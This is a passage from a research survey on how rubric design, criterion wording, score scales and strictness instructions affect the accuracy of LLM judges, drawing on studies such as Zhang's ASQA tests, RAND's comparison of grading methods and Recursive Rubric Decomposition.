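The Moon question shows why. Suppose a model answers only "384,400 km". A judge that lists the answer's claims finds one, confirms it and has nothing left to check. A judge that lists the reference's claims finds two, the distance and the elliptical orbit, and marks the orbit as missing from the answer. Additions cause the opposite problem. If an answer gives the right distance and reason but wrongly adds that the Moon is larger than Mars, only a judge that lists the answer's claims has a reason to check the addition.

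On ASQA, a judge that checked the claims in both the answer and the reference was 7.5 to 13 points less accurate than one that listed only the reference's claims, even though checking both should catch errors as well as omissions. Zhang didn't establish why. The judge may be more likely to overlook what is missing when every claim in the answer is correct.

The weakness of listing the answer's claims doesn't seem to come from the prompt's wording. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 got 78% right with each of three versions of the answer-claims prompt, including one that explicitly asked about completeness, and 88% to 94% with three versions of the overall prompt. Changing the output length limit didn't close the gap either.

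The survey by Chen and colleagues cites Zhang's work as evidence that splitting a judgement makes omissions harder to find. The current version of Zhang's paper supports this for splitting the answer into claims, but shows that splitting the reference into claims makes omissions easier to find.

#### When the labels are looser

All of these accuracies depend on treating an incomplete answer as only partly supported. Zhang also labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and was more lenient on nine of them, all incomplete ASQA answers. For example, Zhang considered one candidate fully supported although it gave only the date the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified, while the reference also covered its passage.

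Those nine labels reversed the order of the designs. Under the strict labels, GPT-4.1 got 56 of the 60 right by listing the reference's claims, 50 with an overall judgement and 49 by listing the answer's claims. Under Zhang's own, looser labels, the figures were 51, 53 and 54. The order was the same for the other two models. Under Zhang's labels, the best and worst designs are only three or four answers apart for each model, and one person did the labelling, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. But the reversal is to be expected, because a judge that is good at finding omissions will lose points whenever answers with omissions are labelled correct.

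A test with ordinary model answers supports the same conclusion. Two models answered 50 ASQA questions in their own words, and Zhang provisionally labelled all 100 answers as complete. Judges that listed the reference's claims accepted only 16% to 38% of the answers. Some answers did omit information, so not all rejections were mistakes. Still, turning every claim in a reference into a requirement carries the same risk as copying criteria from one good answer.

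### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report that the research organisation RAND published in April, compared five ways to grade open-ended answers:

- Single rubric: one call with the task, the rubric and the scoring scale.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the judge checks each item on the experts' list in a separate call and gives it 0 or 1, and the grader adds up the results.
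- Criteria decomposition: a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria with weights.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the judge's error on synthetic examples.

Experts had already graded the answers in all four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school students' essays, HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, BioTAQ has long answers about biology techniques, and TwistDNA has records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

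Criteria decomposition was used only on PERSUADE and HarmBench, and the list of items only on BioTAQ and TwistDNA. Each table cell shows the error with a single rubric, then the error with the rubric split.

| Judge | PERSUADE, decomposed | HarmBench, decomposed | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
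| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

Criteria decomposition was worse than the single rubric in all ten comparisons, by up to 4.4 points on PERSUADE and by 9 to 25 points on HarmBench. Metaprompting made little difference on PERSUADE but raised the error on HarmBench to between 44% and 52%. Prompt optimisation also did badly overall, with errors of 20% to 33% on PERSUADE for every judge except Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their headline error reduction of 9 to 25 points is relative to weaker baseline judges, not to decomposition.

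On BioTAQ, the list of items reduced the error of the three smaller models, by as much as 10.8 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and slightly raised the error of the two larger models. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble with many criteria in one prompt. There were only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

In BioTAQ, the single-rubric judge applied each question's own expert list of 1 to 22 items in one call. The BioTAQ result is therefore about separate calls, and isn't evidence against detailed criteria. The PERSUADE and HarmBench results are about splitting an existing rubric further, and how Dev and colleagues split it may explain much of the worse results. A model wrote the subcriteria, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues think the weights fitted those examples too closely.

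HarmBench's overall judgement is also probably a poor candidate for splitting into separate checks. Three people judged whether each reply carried out the harmful request, and their verdicts added up to a score from 0 to 3. Clear refusals and clear compliance belong at the ends of that scale, but a weighted total of nine subcriteria can easily put them in the middle.

### The case for separate checks

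#### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression of an answer influences the marks for its separate qualities. For example, an essay with elegant sentences may get a higher mark for its evidence than the evidence deserves. Splitting the rubric into separate checks doesn't prevent this if the grader gives all the marks in one call.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect with twelve judges on Brazilian practice exam essays, which get a separate mark for each of five competencies. Marks for different competencies would rise and fall together anyway, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge harshness and competency difficulty, then measured the correlation between the leftover differences. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending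 on the judge.

In a follow-up test with six cheap judges, marking each competency in a separate call lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. The correlation fell for five of the six judges. The test didn't show whether the marks also became more accurate.

Halo effects are no reason to prefer human raters to language models. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models showed stronger halo effects than trained human raters, but the two groups marked different essays on different scales. When both marked the same English essays on the same scales, the models' median correlations between scales were 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on another, while the human raters' were between 0.36 and 0.59.

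Separate calls may have little effect on accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three language model judges with Jev on nine sets of human-graded answers. They ran each judge twice on the same criteria, once with a call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. Each method gave 27 comparisons with Jev, and the language models were significantly more accurate in four with separate calls and three with a single call. This measures the effect only indirectly, but a large benefit from separate calls would probably have shown up. Using one call for the whole rubric cut the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021, although the saving in cost was smaller.

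#### Auditable verdicts

With separate verdicts, a person can see which criteria an answer failed, read the judge's explanations and check which criteria the judge gets wrong. In a test of chatbot replies by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An overall agreement figure would not have shown that difference. The explanations are less useful than they look, because a judge can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its verdict.

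Separate verdicts can also guide improvements. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model review scientific papers with a one-line instruction, and the reviews scored 0.47 on a ten-criterion rubric. A second model rewrote the instruction using feedback on the failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85, about the same as with an expert's instructions (0.82). When a different judge graded new reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74. A single call is enough to get these advantages, since a judge can return a verdict and an explanation for every criterion in one reply.

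#### Recursive rubric refinement

The largest reported gains from splitting a rubric come from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, which presents Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A model drafts criteria from the question and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it is too broad to tell good answers apart, so the model splits it into narrower ones. One filter then discards any criterion that favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o, and another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

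RRD also adjusts the weights for overlap. The researchers derived an upper limit on how often a weighted rubric picks the wrong answer from a pair:

probability of error ≤ exp(−½ (*w*ᵀ*μ*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Σw*))

Here *w* is the list of weights, *μ* measures how well each criterion separates good answers from bad ones, and *Σ* describes how much the criteria's errors vary and coincide. The top of the fraction grows with every useful criterion, and the bottom grows when criteria make the same mistakes. RRD estimates this overlap from verdicts on unlabelled answers and sets the weights so that a group of similar criteria doesn't dominate the score.

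In each test, a judge had to pick the better of two answers. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
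| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Showing the rubric writer sample answers produced 11.2 of the 17.7 points GPT-4o gained on JudgeBench. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, and the adjusted weights added 3.3. In the other three columns, a rubric written with sample answers was slightly worse than no rubric, so the whole gain came from the refinement.

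Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, its accuracy on JudgeBench with RRD was 62.3% instead of 73.3%. So some of the benefit probably comes from seeing a better model's answers, not from finer criteria.

Overlap began to reduce accuracy as the rubrics grew. When the researchers let the process run until 20 proposals had been rejected instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%. With adjusted weights, it hardly changed, at 73.1%.

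Rubrics from RRD also worked as training rewards. Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy on a difficult subset of HealthBench. These gains are better evidence than the rise in reward, because each method's reward came from its own rubrics.

### Why the results conflict

The studies changed different things and compared the results with different standards.

| Study | What it split | Standard | Result of splitting |
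|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, answer claims | The answer | Complete and correct | Worse on omissions, level or better on misconceptions |
| Zhang, reference claims | The reference | Complete and correct | Much better on ASQA |
| RAND, decomposition | The rubric | Experts' scores for the whole answer | Worse |
| RAND, list of items | The calls | Experts' scores from a list of items or a task scale | Mixed on BioTAQ, worse on TwistDNA |
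| RRD | The rubric | The better of two answers | Better |
| Sunkavalli | The calls | None, measured halo only | Less halo |

The most important difference is probably whether the rubric is used to compare answers or to score each one. RRD looks for criteria that many of the sample answers fail, because a criterion that two answers both pass can't help the judge choose between them. If a criterion is too strict, both answers tend to lose the point and their order stays the same. Dev and colleagues compared the score itself with an expert's, so every wrongly lost point counted as an error.

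How people produced the human marks also matters. PERSUADE's experts gave each essay one mark from 1 to 6 for overall quality, so a judge with separate criteria has to estimate how the experts weighed those criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which covers student answers in economics and medical education, people instead marked each criterion, and the overall score was the sum of those marks. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one of the human raters with a language model didn't reduce agreement, and many of the remaining differences cancelled out when the marks were summed.

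Comparisons between datasets can't show whether one overall mark works better than several separate ones. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), LLM scores agreed most with human scores on a set of essays with one overall mark, and only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.32) on a set with six marks per essay. But the two sets had different essays and different human raters. When Huynh and colleagues compared both kinds of rubric on the same material, neither was consistently better, partly because the result depended on how they combined the marks.

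How the criteria are produced matters too. RRD discards criteria that favour weak answers or repeat other criteria. The subcriteria in the RAND study were not tested for either problem, though a person reviewed them and made no changes.

A designer should start with what the score is for. Separate criteria suit a task with distinct requirements that people would check one by one. An overall judgement is a better fit when people would give the work a single mark, or when faults matter only in combination. If completeness matters, the judge should work from a list of what a complete answer needs, and someone should remove any item that a good answer could leave out.

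### Whether better judges need less detail

Another argument for coarse rubrics is that judges keep improving. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Detailed criteria do part of the judge's work, such as recalling facts and deciding what to look for.
2. A better judge can do more of this work itself.
3. Every added criterion is another chance to reject a valid answer.
4. So the more reliable the judge, the coarser the rubric should be.

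Some evidence supports the second premise. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, uses separate yes/no criteria partly because a single overall score needs a strong judge to combine many qualities reliably. On BioTAQ, separate calls seemed to help only the smaller models. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that stronger judges were generally less sensitive to prompt changes that shouldn't affect the score.

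But strong judges still benefit from detail. Opus 4.6 was the most accurate overall judge in Zhang's ASQA test, yet listing the reference's claims raised its accuracy by 12.5 points. GPT-4.1 gained 21 points, so detail may matter less as judges improve. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed prompts made the scores of judges, including GPT-4o, more consistent. This is weaker evidence than Zhang's, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

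The third premise also weakens as judges improve. At a false rejection rate of 5% per criterion, a judge applying ten criteria rejects 40% of fully correct answers, but at 0.5% it rejects only 4.9%. A more reliable judge has less need for a long checklist, but it can also apply one with fewer false rejections.

The main problem is that even a reliable judge may not know what the designer wants. A judge who knew everything about astronomy still couldn't tell whether answer D, which gives the Moon's nearest and farthest distances, should pass the criterion "gives the distance". When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced their language model judges with more expensive models from the same companies, the new judges repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they couldn't rule out other causes,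 and two of the three expensive models were older than the ones they replaced.

Judges also differ in how strictly they mark. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found that all twelve judges correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, further from the human average. A coarser rubric makes the standard depend more on the judge, so a routine model update can change the scores of identical answers.

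The argument works best for detail that explains how to judge, such as instructions to read carefully or definitions of ordinary words. A strong judge may also not need to be told the distance to the Moon. But the rubric still has to specify how much rounding to accept, whether a range is acceptable and which omissions matter, because these are decisions about the task that even a very skilled judge can't infer.

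## How the wording of criteria and judge prompts changes verdicts

The wording of a criterion determines which differences between answers affect the grade. Other parts of the judge's prompt, such as graded examples, the list of possible scores and instructions to be strict, can each change verdicts too.

### One criterion in three versions

On the question "How far is the Moon, and why does the distance vary?", a rubric writer could put everything into a single criterion. Here are three ways to word it:

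- Version 1: "States 384,400 km and an elliptical orbit."
- Version 2: "Gives a plausible distance and explanation."
- Version 3: "Gives an average distance within 1% of 384,400 km, in any unit, or a nearest and a farthest distance within 1% of 363,000 km and 405,000 km. Names the orbit's non-circular shape, in any words, as the reason why the distance varies."

| Answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
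|---|---|---|---|
| A: "384,400 km on average; the orbit is elliptical." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: "About 239,000 miles; the orbit is not a circle." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C: "Roughly 385,000 km; elliptical orbit." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D: "Between about 363,000 and 405,000 km; elliptical orbit." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| E: "384,400 km, because the Moon is slowly receding." | Fail | Could pass | Fail |
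| F: "About 300,000 km; elliptical orbit." | Fail | Could pass | Fail |

Version 1 accepts only A if read literally. C fails because it rounds the distance up by 600 km, and B fails because it uses miles and because it doesn't contain the word "elliptical". The wording justifies failing both, though a generous judge might still pass them.

Version 2 accepts all the good answers but may also accept E and F. The Moon is receding, and 300,000 km has the right number of digits, so a judge that checks neither claim could find both answers plausible.

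Version 3 accepts A to D and rejects E and F. Its 1% margin runs from about 380,600 to 388,200 km, which includes B and C but not F. D passes under the alternative for the nearest and farthest distances. E fails because it doesn't mention the shape of the orbit.

The length of a criterion is a poor guide to how strict it is. Version 3 is six times as long as version 1 and accepts four times as many of the answers. Requirements added with "and" can only reduce the set of answers that pass, while alternatives added with "or" and phrases like "in any unit" can only enlarge it.

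A judge following version 3 would still reject the equally good reason that the Earth is not at the centre of the Moon's orbit. The writer could add this as another alternative, but more valid answers may turn up later. Some judge prompts therefore contain general tolerance clauses, which list differences to ignore on every question.

### What tolerance clauses leave to the judge

The judge prompt for grading research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* has two clauses that allow valid variation. If a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", a plan may use other examples, provided they are valid and reasonable. The judge also receives a reference solution, but a plan may make different design choices if they are valid and it justifies them correctly. Another instruction makes the grading stricter by forbidding the judge to give credit to a plan that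 merely claims to meet a requirement.

Other graders have narrower rules.

| Grader | Differences to ignore | What the judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Digits beyond the last significant figure of the reference answer | Which figure is the last significant one |
| SimpleQA Verified | Differences within a range printed in the reference answer | Very little, if the answer is a single number |
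| The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark | Capitals, hyphens and spacing | Very little |
| PHANTOM RECALL | Paraphrases and neutral extra detail | Which details are neutral |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | Other examples and other design choices, if valid | Which of them are valid |

Even a rule about digits can be unclear. In "384,400", the last significant figure could be the second 4 or either of the zeros. An answer of 384,399 km passes if the reference value was rounded to the nearest hundred, but fails if the final zero is significant. Stating the accepted range in the criterion avoids this ambiguity.

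A judge can apply a rule about spacing or digits by comparing two texts, but it needs to know the subject to apply words like "valid" and "neutral". Criteria that use such words can accept good answers that nobody foresaw, but they make verdicts less predictable. For example, "names a correct reason, such as an elliptical orbit" would accept the answer about the Earth's position. The judge would also have to know that the Moon's slow recession is not a correct reason.

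### Examples, context and separate calls

Huynh and colleagues tested several changes to judge prompts with two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The judges graded school essays from three writing tasks, with four or five criteria per task, and replies from InfoBench, which uses yes/no questions. Huynh and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with people using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1.

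The researchers tried three formats. The first put all the criteria in one call, and the second gave each criterion its own call. The third also used separate calls, but added context and three marked examples: one good, one middling and one poor. The essay columns below are averages over the 13 criteria.

| Format | GPT-4o, essays | Llama, essays | GPT-4o, InfoBench | Llama, InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
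| One call | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Separate calls | 0.552 | 0.603 | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Separate calls, examples and context | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.471 | 0.426 |

When GPT-4o judged the essays, examples and context improved its agreement on all 13 criteria, while separate calls made almost no difference on average. Llama's agreement improved with separate calls but, on average, not with examples and context. Because the examples and context were always added together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped GPT-4o.

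On InfoBench, asking the questions in separate calls made a large difference to both judges. When all the questions were in one call, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes", perhaps because an early verdict influenced the later ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found little benefit from separate calls in an indirect comparison, so the effect probably depends on the judge and the material.

The examples may have done little on InfoBench because they came from other instructions and had different questions. The essay examples were answers to the same task as the essay being marked, and people had marked them on the same criteria. A rubric writer who adds examples should probably choose ones that require the same judgments as the answers to be graded.

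Removing examples from a judge prompt can raise or lower agreement. Huynh and colleagues cut the examples in their prompts for the overall essay mark from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one task and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. Only the examples for the first two tasks included explanations of their marks. The researchers suggest that the explanations may matter more than the marks, although the third task was also the only one with a task-specific rubric. Llama's agreement hardly changed on any of the tasks.

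They also suggest that a complex overall rubric lowers agreement because the rater has to weigh many related qualities at once. On the essay task with the most complex rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall mark, even when it scored all the criteria in one call. On the two tasks with simpler rubrics, it agreed better on the overall mark than on most of the criteria. But Llama's results don't fit this explanation, because on the complex task it agreed with people better on the overall mark than on any of the separate criteria.

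#### Examples inside the criterion

A writer can also put examples in the criterion. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark that grades AI research assistants on 2,593 human-written criteria. They added short "(e.g., ...)" lists of things like a relevant study or policy. They also had a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples. The table gives the judge's macro F1 against experts' pass/fail verdicts on reports from three research assistants. The figures match the paper's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

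| Reports by | Without examples | With short examples | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples raised agreement by one to three points, and the model's rewriting lowered it by about 20. A judge that passed the right share of answers but chose them at random would get a macro F1 of about 0.5, so the rewritten criteria were nearly useless for predicting the experts' verdicts.

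Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The experts had presumably applied the original wording, so a judge could have followed the new criteria correctly and still disagreed with the experts. Dev and colleagues saw similar harm on HarmBench when a model expanded the rubric. When a model expands a criterion, the result is in effect a new criterion, and someone should check that it still has the same requirements.

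A judge may treat the examples in a criterion as requirements. If a criterion reads "gives a reason (e.g. the orbit is elliptical)", a judge that reads it literally could fail answers that give any other reason. The "such as" clause in the research-plan prompt prevents that reading.

### Score levels and partial credit

A scale with more levels can record partial success, but it also gives graders more ways to disagree. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement with the experts, measured by macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. The researchers concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative.

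That comparison favours two levels. The researchers counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" instead of asking for new pass/fail verdicts. Merging two levels cannot lower the share of identical verdicts, because verdicts that matched before still match, and some that differed now match too.

Macro F1 also has a different chance level on each scale. If a judge gives each verdict at the right overall rate but at random, its expected macro F1 is about 1/*k* for *k* levels, or 0.50 for two levels and 0.33 for three. To allow for this, the average scores can be converted to a scale on which random verdicts score 0 and perfect ones score 1:

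adjusted score = (macro F1 − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

This gives about 0.46 for two levels and 0.32 for three. Pass/fail verdicts still agree better, but the gap narrows from 0.19 to 0.14.

The choice of scale didn't affect the ranking of the three research assistants. With half marks for partly met criteria, Gemini scored 67.7%, OpenAI 66.4% and Perplexity 56.6%. Without them, the scores were 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Half marks matter more when someone needs to know how close an answer came to meeting the criteria, or when a fixed pass mark applies.

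Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found a similar decline when Qwen 2.5 72B graded students' short answers to science questions. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and Cohen's kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the lower odds of guessing correctly among five labels can't explain the whole decline.

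But the five labels ("correct", "partially correct", "contradictory", "irrelevant" and "non-domain") are categories, not steps on a scale. An irrelevant answer, for example, is not simply worse or better than a contradictory one. The experiment shows that finer categories were harder to apply, but it doesn't quite show that a 5-point scale is harder than a 2-point one. It is still relevant to partial credit, because the judge's most common mistake was to confuse correct and partially correct answers, in both directions.

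A rubric can reduce this confusion by defining the middle level by its content. On the Moon question, "partially satisfied" could describe E (wrong reason), F (wrong distance) or D (no average). "Gives the correct distance or the correct reason, but not both" is clearer. Two pass/fail criteria, one for the distance and one for the reason, give E and F the same half marks without requiring the judge to decide what "partially" means.

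### Numbers that influence the judge

When a rubric uses numbers, each one should stand only for the description attached to it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by turning scales upside down. If 5 meant "excellent" in the original rubric, then 1 meant "excellent" in the reversed one, and the rest of the rubric stayed the same. They then converted the reversed scores back:

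converted score = lowest possible score + highest possible score − score given

On a scale of 1 to 5, the converted score is 6 minus the judge's score. A judge that followed the reversed descriptions perfectly would give the same converted score as its score under the original rubric, apart from normal variation between runs. To measure that variation, the researchers ran the original rubric twice. The effect of reversal is the agreement between the two original runs minus the agreement between an original run and the reversed run.

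Here are the results for three of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people have rated.

| Judge | Agreement of two ordinary runs | Agreement of ordinary and reversed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

The other judges were gpt-oss-120B, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3.5. In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversal lowered agreement by more than two points beyond the normal variation. Small model size alone doesn't explain this, since the larger Qwen model was more affected than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. GPT-5.4's agreement barely fell on two benchmarks but dropped 16 points on MT-Bench, which has a 10-point scale.

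Even so, the judges mostly followed the descriptions. If a judge had ignored them and given the same number on the normal and reversed scales, its two verdicts would have matched only for answers it scored 3 out of 5, because a 5 on one scale means the same as a 1 on the other. Reversed scales are unusual, and people would probably make more mistakes with them too. The test is better evidence that the numbers themselves have some influence than that judges disregard rubrics.

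The influence can change a ranking. On BiGGen-Bench, a test of varied language tasks, GPT-4o-mini's two rankings of the competing models, one under each scale, had a Kendall's tau of only 0.29. The model in first place changed for two of the seven judges.

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that reversal generally has less effect on criteria that a judge can check against a text. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring a summary's consistency with its source, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with its largest effect on consistency. They note that some results don't fit the hypothesis. Safety scores, for example, were strongly affected even though the safety criteria are fairly explicit.

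One remedy is to score each answer twice, once with higher numbers for better work and once with lower, and average the results after putting them on the same scale. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, this improved the rank correlation with those ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though never by more than 0.04. It requires a second call to the judge for every answer. A simpler precaution is to use higher numbers for better work, as is usual, and describe every level in words.

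### Criteria that mean the opposite

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic change by reversing the criterion. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench with replies by Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had Mistral 7B rewrite a criterion for each so that it asked for the opposite. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If it followed the criterion, its verdict should have flipped between pass and fail.

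| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Pass both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Fail both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

In almost all the unchanged verdicts, the judge failed the answer on both the original criterion and the reversed one. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because a reply that doesn't mention an ambulance fails both "advises calling an ambulance" and "advises against calling an ambulance". Exactly one of the two criteria must be true only when the reversed one is a strict negation, such as "does not advise calling an ambulance". The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand but don't report how many were strict negations.

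A second test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. Mistral 7B wrote one reply meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it, which produced 493 usable pairs. The judge passed only the reply meant to satisfy the criterion in 37.7% of pairs, passed only the other reply in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each reply would give 25%, 25% and 50%.

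The judge therefore passed about 59% of the replies meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. If the replies were as intended, its false rejection rate *r* was 41% and its false acceptance rate *a* was 40%, so 1 − *r* − *a* was only about 0.2. A judge this weak would give the same verdict after many changes in wording simply because it can't grade well, and the small model that wrote the replies may have added errors. The results are a good reason not to use this judge for medical criteria, but they are weak evidence about larger judges.

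Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the conversations or replies. On HealthBench, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on failures) was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy is to be expected even if the judge is sound. Most replies will fail a criterion that requires an obscure detail, so a classifier can predict many verdicts from how demanding the criteria are.

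A simple check for any judge is to replace a few criteria with their strict negations and see whether the verdicts change. If they don't, refining the wording further is unlikely to help, and the designer should first try a stronger judge.

### Instructions to be strict or lenient

An instruction to be strict usually lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate, but it doesn't define which answers are acceptable. If the criterion is "gives the distance", a strict judge is more likely to fail D, but it still has no rule on whether miles are acceptable. An instruction to be lenient could make the judge more likely to pass B and C, but also E and F.

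In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, three judges, GPT-5-Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded plans for 100 machine-learning projects more strictly than the experts did. When most experts considered a criterion met, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. If the experts were right, *r*, the share of met criteria that a judge wrongly rejects, was between 51% and 78%.

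The judge's prompt explains some of this. It asks the judge to be "as strict as possible", though also unbiased and reasonable, and to look for weaknesses before grading. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan satisfies seven conditions:

- It covers everything in the criterion.
- It is specific about how to do it.
- It has no overlooked flaws.
- It is well justified.
- It is efficient in cost and effort.
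- It raises no ethical problems.
- It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

Errors add up across these seven conditions as they do across the items of an all-or-nothing rubric. If the judge wrongly rejects each condition 10% of the time, and these errors are independent, a good plan fails the criterion 52% of the time.

But the experts had nearly the same seven conditions and were also told to be strict and to fail a criterion if the plan had any relevant weakness. They still marked criteria as met if the plan addressed them, even imperfectly, and so accepted 74% of them for the original model's plans and 80% for the trained model's. The judges applied a much stricter standard to similar wording, accepting between 18% and 41% on the full set of machine-learning projects.

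Many of the experts' verdicts were probably false acceptances if the standard is the written conditions, but the judges made a great many false rejections if the standard is the experts' practice. A designer who wants the judge to match the experts should describe what the experts actually accept, for example "addresses the requirement, even if some details are missing".

The researchers adopted the strict wording because they found that models small enough for them to run themselves were too lenient. They told their grader, Qwen3-30B, to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, which made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude's. They then used the same form of grading with the three larger judges. An instruction that corrects a lenient judge may make a stricter one too harsh, so it needs testing again whenever the judge changes.

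Strict conditions can still be useful for training. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that a small Qwen model trained with both the project-specific criteria and the seven conditions satisfied 29.7% of criteria, compared with 19.8% for a model trained without the conditions. That test favoured the first model because Claude applied the same conditions when grading. But when language models compared whole plans instead, they also preferred the first model's plans 69% of the time.

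A rubric's strictness should matter less when a judge only has to choose the better of two answers. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use this idea to find unreliable verdicts. On two benchmarks, they had five judges compare each pair of answers in both orders under three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one and one that asked for evidence first. Any shift in preference across these six conditions counts toward a risk score for that verdict, along with signs of uncertainty and disagreement among the judges.

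Across five benchmarks, the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores had an average error rate of 14.7%, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method. Only two of the benchmarks included the strict rubric, and the score combines several signals, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of strictness alone.

### Letting the judge answer "cannot assess"

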